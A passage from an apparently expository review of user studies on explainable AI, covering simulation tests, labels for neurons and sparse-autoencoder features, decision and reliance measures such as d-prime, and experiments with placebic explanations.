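One of their failures helps to show what participants were missing. The model judged a review that called a film "bittersweet" as positive. An edited version replaced that word with "teary" and changed two others, and the model judged it negative. Anchor, a method that looks for words that are enough to make a prediction very likely, had explained the original judgement with the single word "bittersweet". That explanation might be true, but it doesn't show what the model does without the word. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 predictions for this review were right.

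Colin and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 1,150 people. Each person trained either with one kind of explanation or without any, which avoids a weakness in Hase and Bansal's design, where everyone did the unexplained round first and could have improved simply through practice. There were three sessions, each with five training images followed by seven test images. Participants saw no explanations during the tests but could look back at the training examples, because some of Hase and Bansal's participants had found it hard to remember what they had learned. The researchers scored each method by its utility:

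Utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

A utility of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. Colin and colleagues combined the results of the three sessions into one number for each method.

In the first task, the classifier had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. People who trained with Grad-CAM heatmaps correctly predicted about 82% of its outputs, compared with 62% for people who trained without explanations, a utility of 1.34. In the second task, the classifier separated leaves from two plant families that non-experts find hard to tell apart, and the best methods reached a utility of 1.13. In the third, the classifier had to tell kit foxes from red foxes and was wrong on half of the pictures the researchers chose. None of the six methods helped people predict its outputs in this task.

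Colin and colleagues suspect that participants failed on the fox task because a heatmap shows which parts of an image a classifier uses, but not which features of those parts matter. If the heatmap highlights the ears, we still don't know whether the classifier uses their pointedness or their width. Heatmaps were also less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, which supports this explanation. It remains a hypothesis because the study had only three tasks, though many of Baer and colleagues' participants seem to have had the same difficulty.

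The control heatmaps, which had nothing to do with the classifier, gave a utility of 0.95 for the dogs and wolves, 0.94 for the foxes and 1.02 for the leaves. Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) repeats their finding that people predicted the AI worse with these heatmaps than with none. The differences seem too small and inconsistent to establish this, but the results do show that the gains from Grad-CAM came from the content of its heatmaps and not just from having a heatmap.

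A computed faithfulness score was a poor guide to which heatmaps would help. In the two tasks where explanations were useful, some of the methods with the best scores were among the least useful to people. Faithfulness may still matter. Baer and colleagues point out that real methods also differ in how their heatmaps look and how complicated they are, and any of these differences could have hidden a benefit of being faithful, so they moved a single kind of heatmap sideways instead of comparing several methods.

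*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compares ratings, tests of ability and computed scores. The 166 participants were graduates in information or communication technology, and each saw heatmaps from one of three methods. For each class of object, such as ostriches, they saw three photographs with their heatmaps and estimated how often the classifier got that class right. They then predicted which of six further photographs it would classify correctly. This differs slightly from forward simulation, because participants predicted whether the classifier would be correct rather than what it would output.

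The three families of measures disagreed about which method was best:

- Ratings of satisfaction and trust showed no significant differences between the methods.
- People with Grad-CAM heatmaps made the best estimates, off by 18 percentage points on average, against 20 for guided backpropagation and 21 for LIME.
- Guided backpropagation, which tends to highlight edges, had the best value on four of the seven computed scores.

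Among people who saw LIME heatmaps, better computed scores on a standard faithfulness test even went with worse estimates. Kares and colleagues had no group without heatmaps, so they could rank the methods but not show that any of them helped. In every group, participants were wrong about the further photographs 37% to 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Before starting, 96% had agreed that they understood well how to evaluate a classifier with heatmaps.

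### Predicting well without understanding

Rahnama objects that a simulation score can't show whether people learned something from the explanation or already knew it. A loan officer will expect a model to refuse someone with large debts and no income, whatever the explanation contains. A no-explanation control mostly solves this problem, because the officer would make the same correct prediction without the explanation. It doesn't help when participants fail because they know too little about the task. A heatmap that highlights the margin of a leaf may be perfectly faithful and still useless to someone who has never compared leaf margins. The low score then looks like a fault in the explanation, which is Rahnama's blame problem again.

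Artificial curves keep people from relying on prior knowledge, but the task is quite unlike any that a loan officer does. Even with these curves, people can predict well and still have the wrong idea. Of the 23 people in Baer and colleagues' fully correct group who scored 16 or more, only 12 named the right rule. Nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some of those 11 may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words, which is difficult with abstract curves. Conversely, of the 17 people in the 85% group who named the right rule, only 8 scored 16 or more.

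A wrong rule can also produce good scores if the test cases are too much alike. Suppose the bank's model refuses loans that are long for the applicant's income, but a participant concludes that it refuses every loan longer than 36 months. If most of the long loans in the test belong to people with modest incomes, she will score very well. To catch her mistake, researchers have to include cases where the two rules give different answers, such as a high earner who wants a 48-month loan. Counterfactual simulation is a natural way to create these cases, because researchers can raise an applicant's income without changing the loan length.

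A simulation score therefore measures how well people predict the model on inputs like those in the test. A high score doesn't guarantee that they can explain the model or make better decisions with its help.

### Labels for neurons and features

The risk that a rule fits only the examples already seen is greater when researchers explain part of a network instead of its output. A neuron is one of the many numbers a network computes on the way to its answer, and it activates strongly on some inputs and weakly on others. To find out what it responds to, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most, look for a common feature, and write a label such as "song titles". They can test this label as an explanation by forward simulation, in which they give people the label and a new piece of text and ask whether the neuron will activate.

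*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows why the text needs to be fresh. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer of the language model BERT activated most on those about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it activated most on those that began with a date and described an event. In a collection of novels, the top sentences were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each collection would have suggested a convincing label that failed on the other two.

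To see how common this was, the researchers showed two annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them how each set was chosen. Some sets contained the sentences that most activated a neuron. Others contained the top sentences for a random direction, which is a random weighted mixture of all the neurons in the layer. The rest contained random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random sets. Across the four collections of text in the study, each neuron averaged about 2.5 different patterns.

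The patterns in the top sentences were mostly real, but they were just as common for mixtures that nobody would expect to mean anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this partly to the way BERT represents text. It gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Each collection of text also occupies its own region, so the sentences at the far end differ from one collection to another. Annotators also contributed, and some found patterns much more readily than others. The study examined only 25 neurons in detail, all in one fairly old model, but its recommendation to check labels on several collections of text is easy to follow.

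Researchers now more often label features, which they obtain with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that rewrites the first network's internal numbers as a longer list in which only a few entries are active at a time. Each entry is a feature, usually easier to name than a neuron. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on a system that searches medical literature and got features with labels such as "kidney stones" and "quality of life". They interpreted the features using one collection of medical texts and found that the interpretations carried over to five others. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend this kind of check, although no people took part in it.

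A network can have many thousands of features, too many for experts to check, so most researchers use a language model in place of a person. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is a careful example. Two language models each write labels and test the other's, using separate articles for writing and testing. The test includes passages that activate a similar feature but not the one being labeled, which are harder than random passages. For example, the label "kidney stones" should distinguish passages about stones from passages about other kidney disease, and a test that contrasts them only with passages about skin rashes would not show whether it does. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) applies the same idea to images, asking a language model which of two images activates a feature more.

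Even a test on fresh text can fail to measure the quality of the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored tests from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists features and their labels. In these tests, a language model is shown a passage with some words or word parts marked and has to say whether they fit the label. The software that built the tests had marked an average of 3.6 items in passages where the feature was inactive and 1.9 where it was active. A rule that only counted the marks reached an accuracy of .969, while the language models that read the labels reached .838. This rule was given the number of marks in the inactive passages in advance. A version without that information still scored .902 on 500 new features, compared with .844 for the language models.

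Chen found no sign that the language models were using the number of marks, and doesn't show that any published ranking of features is wrong. But a score of .84 is little evidence about a label's quality if a rule that ignores the label can score .90. Chen proposes counting a score as evidence only if it beats every such rule and drops to the rules' level when the labels are shuffled. In a version of the test without these cues, one scoring model's predictions correlated at .33 with the features' true activity when it had the real labels, and at .01 when it had shuffled ones. Researchers could run the same check on people by giving some participants the label of a different feature.

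## Measuring the decisions people make with an explanation

Someone who can predict a model's output may still not know when to disagree with it. A loan officer has to judge whether an applicant will repay, so the most direct test of an explanation is whether people make better decisions with it. Participants see a case, the model's advice and sometimes an explanation, then give their own answer. Researchers compare that answer with the correct one instead of with the model's output, so they need cases whose outcome they already know, such as old loans.

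### The comparisons the test needs

As in a simulation test, researchers need a control group that gets no explanations, only the advice. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment without one. Five anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery, and did better with a model's predictions and explanations than with neither. Nobody saw the predictions alone, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

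Researchers also need to know how well the model does by itself. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) use the term "complementary performance" for cases where the person and the model together are more accurate than either alone. They found it in none of eight earlier studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions. In one of these studies, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the model's help, but the model alone was right 87% of the time.

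This is the usual result. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) summarises a meta-analysis of 74 studies, in which people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than both only where people were more accurate than the AI to begin with. Some individuals still beat the AI. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's predictions were more accurate than it was, though a few may just have been lucky. And if the law requires a person to make the decision, a bank will want to know whether explanations help that person, even if the model alone would do better.

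Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A definition quoted in the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) requires people both to tell right advice from wrong and to act on the difference. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) objects that this definition judges people by whether the advice turns out to be right, which they can't know when they decide. If a model is usually better than a loan officer at a certain kind of case, it is sensible for her to follow it, even if it turns out to be wrong. The paper suggests asking instead whether people defer to the model when they should expect it to do better than they would. This is fairer to the officer but harder to measure, because researchers have to estimate how well she and the model each do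 on that kind of case.

### How accuracy can rise without better judgement

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 75% of the time. Without explanations, people accept 80% of its right advice and 50% of its wrong advice. With explanations, they accept 90% of the right advice and 66% of the wrong advice. Because the questions are yes-or-no, anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the question right.

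| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 50% | 66% |
| Accuracy, model right 75% of the time | .75 × .80 + .25 × .50 = .725 | .75 × .90 + .25 × .34 = .760 |
| Accuracy, model right 50% of the time | .50 × .80 + .50 × .50 = .650 | .50 × .90 + .50 × .34 = .620 |
| d-prime | 0.84 | 0.87 |

Accuracy rises from .725 to .760, which looks like evidence that explanations helped people judge the advice. To check, we can use d-prime, a measure from signal detection theory. Imagine that each piece of advice strikes a person as more or less believable, and that she accepts it if it passes some threshold. Right advice will on average seem more believable than wrong advice if she has any ability to tell them apart. If believability follows a bell curve for each kind of advice, d-prime is the distance between the centres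 of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains. It can be calculated from the acceptance rates:

d-prime = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, 66% becomes 0.41, 80% becomes 0.84 and 90% becomes 1.28. D-prime is 0.84 − 0 = 0.84 without explanations and 1.28 − 0.41 = 0.87 with them. With explanations, people are hardly any better at telling right advice from wrong. They have mostly lowered their threshold for accepting advice, which makes them more accurate because the model is usually right.

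If the model is right only half the time, the same behaviour lowers people's accuracy from .65 to .62. The explanations raise accuracy by 10 points when the advice is right and lower it by 16 when the advice is wrong, so they help only if the model is right more than 16/26, or about 62%, of the time. A company that tested the explanations on easy cases could make decisions worse by using them on hard ones.

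Complementary performance doesn't rule this out either. Someone who accepted all the advice in the first scenario would score .75, the same as the model. People with explanations score .760, so they beat the model, and they may also beat what they would have scored alone. But their score rose from .725 to .760 almost entirely because they complied more.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1 on cases chosen so that it was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised people's accuracy by about 3 percentage points. With explanations, people accepted 74.6% of right advice, up from 69.9% without them, and 62.3% of wrong advice, up from 60.0%. The two increases did not differ detectably. If the model had been right half the time, the same acceptance rates would have given a gain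 of only about 1 point. Even with explanations, people were right about 65% of the time, less than the 75% they would have reached by accepting all the advice.

More compliance can therefore be an improvement. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets. When the AI disagreed with people's first judgement, they switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. People weren't very good at telling right advice from wrong, and they also ignored a lot of good advice. An experiment should report these two problems separately. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) has the same aim, and compares people with an ideally rational decision-maker.

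### One food task, tested both ways

Buçinca and colleagues ran their food task as both a prediction test and a decision test, so we can see whether the prediction test is a good substitute for the decision test. Participants saw 24 plates of food, each with a question such as whether fat made up at least 30% of the nutrients. The simulated AI got 18 of the 24 right. For half of the plates, the explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and for the rest it showed four plates the AI had classed as similar. An attentive person could often find the AI's mistake in the explanation. One list named avocados and bacon when the plate held apples and beets, and one set of similar plates showed sweet potato fries when the food was churros.

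In the prediction experiment, 183 people learned the true fat content and predicted what the AI would answer. In the decision experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 got the AI's advice without explanations, and 65 got its advice with explanations.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction: trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
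| Prediction: share correct | .64 | .64 |
| Decision: trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Decision: share correct when the advice was right | .78 | .81 |
| Decision: share correct when the advice was wrong | .63 | .48 |

The trust ratings reversed between the two experiments, by small but statistically significant margins. The prediction scores showed no difference between the explanations. But when the advice was wrong, people making decisions were right 63% of the time when the explanation showed similar plates and 48% of the time when it showed lists, which they trusted more.

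Overall accuracy would not have shown this either. Weighting the last two rows by how often the AI was right gives an overall accuracy of .74 for similar plates and .73 for lists. The d-primes are about 1.10 and 0.83, so this time the explanations seem to have differed in how well they helped people tell right advice from wrong.

Explanations also raised overall accuracy. People with explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for people with advice only and 46% for people with no AI. The AI alone was right 75% of the time, so there was no complementary performance. The evidence that explanations improved on advice alone is weaker than its p-value of .02 suggests, because the advice-only group had just 19 people and the test appears to have treated all 24 answers from each person as independent. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with nearly the same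 setup and got the same main results. They reported separate accuracy figures for right and wrong advice only for the two kinds of explanation, so we can't tell how much of the gain over advice alone came from people accepting more of the advice.

They suspect trust reversed because the two tasks took different amounts of effort. Predicting the AI's answers required studying its explanations, so people in that experiment preferred the kind that was easier to use. People making decisions could skip the explanation, and may have taken a list of ingredients as a sign of competence without checking it. The experiments didn't measure how closely anyone read, but a small follow-up fits this account. When 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, which probably made them pay more attention, 8 preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction experiment. The follow-up fits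 the accuracy result less well, since these participants said similar plates made errors easier to spot but agreed with more wrong advice when shown those plates.

### When people are as good as the model

Bansal and colleagues thought that earlier studies had left little room for complementary performance because the models were much more accurate than the people. They chose three tasks where people and the model were about equally accurate. In two, people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, with a model that was right 84% of the time. In the third, they answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with a model that was right 65% of the time. Each condition had about 100 people, who learned after every answer whether they had been right and earned more for correct answers.

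The comparison group saw the model's advice and its confidence, for example 63%. This is a harder baseline to beat than advice alone, because people can already tell from low confidence that the model may be wrong. Other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that most influenced the model. For the LSAT, it was a short argument that the researchers had adapted from a test preparation book or written themselves.

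Every group with the model's help achieved complementary performance, meaning it did better than either people or the model alone. On beer reviews, people alone scored .82, the model alone scored .84, and people who saw the model's advice and confidence scored .89. Adding explanations brought no detectable improvement. People who also saw highlights for the model's answer scored .88, and the results for book reviews and the LSAT were similar.

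On beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out. On book reviews, the explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the model's mistakes on book reviews for themselves, and learned from them to trust it less. This is a guess made after seeing the results, but if it is right, a persuasive explanation does less harm when people can easily spot the error.

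The researchers also showed people the case for the second most likely answer whenever the model's confidence was low. This made people less inclined to agree with doubtful advice but did not significantly improve their accuracy. When a person wrote or selected these explanations, more participants called the AI's help useful than in the confidence-only group (70% against 57% on beer reviews), but accuracy again did not improve significantly.

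One reason may be that people rarely used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning. Among 409 sampled participants who described how they had used the AI, 138 mentioned the explanations, but only 17 described using them this way. Another possible reason is that the explanations offered hardly any useful information that people lacked, as a reanalysis of the review data in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests. *In Search of Verifiability* argues more generally that explanations seldom let people verify an answer.

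Feedback may have helped people in all these groups learn when to trust the model. Only 10 of the 74 studies in the meta-analysis gave people feedback on their answers. Berger, Burton and colleagues found that when people got explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone. When people got both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better than either alone, but this estimate rests on only 24 results and is compatible with no benefit. No study varied feedback experimentally, so the difference could be due to something else about the studies that provided it.

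### Showing people the model itself

If post hoc explanations add so little, people might do better with a model simple enough to read. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw the same predictions without the formula. The experiments also used a model with eight features instead of two, with its formula either shown or hidden.

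In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict for an apartment, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. People who could see the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately. However, they followed those predictions no more closely than people who had the hidden eight-feature model, even though they reported more confidence in the model in the first experiment. On ordinary apartments, most would have done better to copy the model's prediction.

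The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model counted every bathroom at full value, so it set the price much too high. People who could see the formula had enough information to work out why, yet in both experiments they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't see it. The visible two-feature model would have ranked best on a simulation test, but it was one of the worst for catching this error.

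The third experiment gave a different result. Participants first estimated all the prices on their own, and saw the model only afterwards. Since a price isn't simply accepted or rejected, the researchers measured how far people moved towards the model:

Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first says $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. On ordinary apartments, the average weight was about the same for the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. This time, people who could see the formula were no worse at correcting the price of the unusual apartment, perhaps because they had already looked at the apartment carefully.

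Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had two explanations for the earlier results. People who could see the formula had guessed the inflated prediction more accurately, and writing down a high number may have raised their own estimate. Alternatively, the formula may have distracted them from the odd number of bathrooms. In the fourth experiment nobody guessed the prediction, and people who saw the formula still corrected it less than people who didn't, so guessing can't be the whole cause. When a message warned that the apartment was unusual, the difference was no longer significant. This fits the distraction explanation, but the warning directed people to the bedrooms and bathrooms, so it might have helped regardless of why they had missed them.

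### Fraud analysts at work

Nearly all the participants so far were lay people doing tasks made up for an experiment. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) worked with three professional fraud analysts who review purchases at an online retailer. The analysts approved or declined real past transactions for which the retailer's model had given an uncertain score. They were right 62% of the time with only the transaction data, 51% when they also saw the model's risk score, and between 57% and 60% when an explanation was added to the score, depending on the attribution method.

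Explanations therefore seemed to restore some of the accuracy that analysts lost when they saw the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the improvement as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it was not. The improvement also depended on a comparison group that did no better than chance, and the analysts were still most accurate without the model.

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the study with the same three analysts and a more realistic design. Half of the transactions in the earlier study were fraudulent, so they lowered the share to the actual rate of 15%. They let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they do at work. They also raised the number of transactions to 500 per condition and added two kinds of fake explanation, one naming features at random and one naming irrelevant details such as the last digits of an IP address.

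They also stopped using accuracy as the main measure. With 15% fraud, an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time while letting every fraud through. They used the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions instead:

Regret = 1 − realised revenue / possible revenue

Approving a fraudulent $100 purchase counted as a loss of $300, because it brings fees and attracts more fraud. Declining a legitimate one counted as a loss of $80, since the customer might pay another way but might also never come back.

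| What the analysts saw | Regret | Seconds per decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% |
| Data and risk score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 81.9% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 80.9% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 83.2% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% |
| Score and irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62 | 81.2% |

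The score made analysts much faster. Adding real explanations to the score slowed them down, significantly for SHAP and TreeInterpreter, and did not significantly change regret or accuracy. LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret, which shows how much the choice of measure can matter, although neither difference from the score alone was significant. Analysts still said they were sure of their decisions over 10 percentage points more often with real explanations than with the score alone. Fake explanations did not increase their confidence and led them to rate the information as worse, but they decided about as well as with real ones.

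The study had only three analysts, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The analysts saw the conditions in a fixed order, with SHAP first among the explanations and the fake ones last, so they may have spent some of the extra time with SHAP getting used to explanations. Because Amarasinghe and colleagues changed so much at once, we can't tell which change removed the apparent benefit, or whether the earlier gain was due to chance.

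## Explanations that contain no information

The fraud analysts in Amarasinghe and colleagues' study gave lower ratings when the explanations were fake, perhaps because the features in them looked odd to an experienced analyst. A placebic explanation only tells readers what they already know, so nothing in it looks odd. For example, a bank could write to its refused applicant, "We refused the loan because your application did not meet our lending criteria," which is true of every refusal. If applicants are as happy with this letter as with one that mentions the 48-month loan, the bank can't tell from a satisfaction survey which letter is better.

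### A favour at the photocopier

The idea comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), which reports an experiment on 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at a university in New York. An experimenter asked to go first and gave no reason, the empty reason "because I have to make copies", or the real reason "because I'm in a rush". The researchers counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

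| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large favour | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

People agreed to a small favour as often when the reason was empty as when it was real. Langer and colleagues think they were following a learned script, saying yes to a small request because it came with a reason, without considering what the reason was. A large favour is more trouble, so people listen to the reason, and an empty one no longer works.

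The groups were small, though, and the difference between 60% and 93% comes down to five people. Langer and colleagues found a significant effect by comparing the no-reason group with the other two groups combined. Suppose we compare it with the empty-reason group alone. Seven of these 30 people refused, and six of the seven had heard no reason. If the reason made no difference and the refusals fell at random between the two groups of 15, the chance that the empty-reason group would get at most one of them is

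[C(15, 0) × C(15, 7) + C(15, 1) × C(15, 6)] / C(30, 7) = 81,510 / 2,035,800

or about 4%. Counting equally lopsided splits in the other direction doubles this to 8%, which misses the usual 5% standard. For large favours, the advantage of the real reason wasn't significant either. An experimenter who knew the hypothesis also ran half of the sessions, and may have asked more nicely when giving a reason.

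People may have noticed that the reason was empty and accepted it anyway, because asking to go first is less rude with a pointless reason than with none. Langer and colleagues tried to separate habit from politeness in a second experiment, in which they mailed a pointless questionnaire to physicians and to people from the telephone directory. The covering letter had either a form they considered usual, such as a signed request, or an unusual one, such as a signed demand. Physicians returned the questionnaire more often when the letter had the usual form (55% against 32%), which fits habit. People from the directory returned it less often when the letter had the usual form (20% against 37%), and Langer and colleagues suggested afterwards that these people were probably used to a different kind of letter.

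The photocopier result became famous anyway. *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, counted 1,514 citations, including uncritical ones in recent applied journals. The blogger looked for replications and found one attempt, Folkes's *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984). Folkes ran two studies at copying machines, with 42 and 96 people, that included Langer and colleagues' requests, and neither reproduced their pattern. These studies were small too, so the failure alone doesn't prove much. But people agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when they heard Langer and colleagues' requests, so they must have been listening to the reason.

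People may also differ in how they respond. *Would you give way at the photocopier?* (2009) describes a later experiment in which the students who adjust their behaviour most to social situations were less likely to give way. The researchers had expected the opposite.

### A diet app with nothing to explain

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested whether the photocopier effect carries over to software. They asked 30 people with a background in IT to plan a diet for an imaginary mother, using a mock-up of an app that recommends meals. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw empty ones and ten saw real ones. With the empty explanations, the app asked for the mother's age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". The real explanation was that the algorithm needed these details to work out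 "the minimal calorie intake, the BMI and nutritional values" for her plan.

Participants then rated statements from 1 to 5. For "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations", the median was 3 without explanations, 4 with empty ones and 5 with real ones. Eight of the ten people with empty explanations agreed that they understood how the app had processed the data, compared with six of the ten with real ones. However, four of those six agreed strongly, and nobody who got empty explanations did.

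Participants rated whether the explanations in the app had made the algorithm more understandable. The median was 1 without explanations, 4 with empty ones and 5 with real ones. These gaps are the largest in the ratings but also the least informative, because people who had seen no explanations could hardly have agreed. For most of the other statements, the empty explanations raised the median by one point. Eiband and colleagues reported medians without significance tests because the groups were small.

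They also recorded what people chose for lunch. The app recommended a salad, but the mother disliked salad and wanted something else as long as it didn't affect her results too much. Four of the ten people with empty explanations chose the salad, as did four of the ten with real ones, but nobody without explanations did. This looks like evidence that an empty explanation can change what people do.

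But the text beside the recommendation did contain some information. It promised "the best result with the recommendation", which was relevant because the mother was willing to eat salad if it made enough of a difference. The reason it gave, that the algorithm had calculated this, adds nothing. The four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for her. The group without explanations saw that the salad was recommended, but apparently didn't see the promise. To find out whether the empty reason had any effect, the researchers would have needed a group that saw the promise without the reason.

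### Empty explanations against useful ones

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, compared empty explanations with what they call actionable ones, which give users new and relevant information that helps them decide what to do. Online workers practised chess puzzles on forks, where one piece attacks two others at once, and pins, where a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. After a wrong move, an assistant recommended the best move. One group got only the recommendation. A second group also got an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous". For the same puzzle, a third group got the actionable explanation "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Participants then tried up to five test puzzles without help.

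The researchers scored each puzzle by how few moves and how little time it took:

Score = 1 / √(number of moves × number of seconds)

Each puzzle needed two correct moves, so someone who made no mistakes and took 30 seconds would score 1/√60, or about .129.

| Explanation | People in the test | Average practice score | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | .119 | .110 |
| Empty | 25 | .130 | .102 |
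| Actionable | 25 | .126 | .129 |

On the test, people who had seen actionable explanations scored significantly higher than people who had seen empty ones (.129 versus .102). That difference is like solving a puzzle without mistakes in 30 seconds instead of 48. The score combines speed and accuracy, so we can't tell whether these people made fewer mistakes or just worked faster. They also scored higher than people who had seen no explanations, but not significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that actionable explanations are better than none.

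The scores also leave out a lot of failures. The researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts because people didn't finish the puzzle, took more than five minutes or made more than ten mistakes, and this removed 27 of the 97 participants. They discarded about the same share in each group, so this probably didn't favour one kind of explanation. But a test should also measure whether people can solve a puzzle at all.

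During practice, people given empty explanations scored significantly higher than people given none, but the benefit was gone by the test. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave people confidence. The explanations may instead have drawn attention to the recommended move, since the rest of the screen blurred briefly whenever an explanation appeared.

Shymanski and colleagues found no significant difference in satisfaction between the three groups. People without explanations were, if anything, slightly more satisfied, and the researchers think the blurring may have annoyed those who got explanations. They had expected almost any coherent explanation to make people more satisfied than none, and in their abstract they present the experiment as confirming this, although the results do not.

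They also conclude that people were equally satisfied with empty and actionable explanations, because the difference between those two groups wasn't significant. But only 32 and 35 people in the groups answered the survey, so the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.7 standard deviations or more, which is fairly large. The survey didn't show a difference between explanations and no explanations either, so perhaps people were mostly rating something else, such as how much they enjoyed the puzzles.

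Their later experiment, *Beyond Satisfaction*, deals with some of these problems. It had 189 participants, 63 in each group, who chose the age at which imaginary people should start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. People who claim later get more each month but for fewer years. During practice, everyone saw the best age after each answer. One group also read empty explanations, such as a statement that claiming at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". For the same case, another group read that the person would live long and so should claim later to get larger monthly payments.

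On the test, people who had seen actionable explanations were off by 2.52 years on average, compared with 2.87 for those who had seen none and 3.05 for those who had seen empty ones. The advantage over empty explanations was statistically significant. The advantage over no explanations was significant when the researchers compared the bonuses people had earned, but not when they compared the errors. Since the bonuses depended on those same errors, the evidence that actionable explanations are better than none is only moderate. Most of the error remained even when the explanations contained a usable rule.

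This time the researchers used equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is small enough to ignore. They found that the average errors of people given empty explanations and people given none differed by less than half a year. Satisfaction with the assistant differed by less than half a point on a seven-point scale between people given empty explanations and people given actionable ones. The researchers could not show equivalence for satisfaction with the practice section or for how much the explanations seemed to help. Both ratings were higher for actionable explanations, but not significantly.

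The claim that people find empty explanations just as satisfying therefore holds for only one of the three ratings, which was mostly about enjoyment. One of its three statements was "I enjoyed the AI agent", and another was that the collaboration was enjoyable. The other two ratings asked whether the practice and the explanations had been useful, and people who made smaller errors on the test tended to rate both higher (correlations of .39 and .32). Participants could see their errors during the test, so they could partly judge whether they had learned anything. As in the chess experiment, people were not significantly more satisfied with empty explanations than with none.

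### Explanations that made the system look worse

An explanation can also lower people's opinion of a system. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed 60 students 40 photographs, each labelled "cat" or "dog" by a simulated classifier. Some students also saw red boxes over the parts of the picture that the classifier had supposedly used. The boxes covered eyes, ears and other telling features for one group, and background or indistinct patches of fur for another. The classifier was right 95% of the time for half of the students and 70% of the time for the rest.

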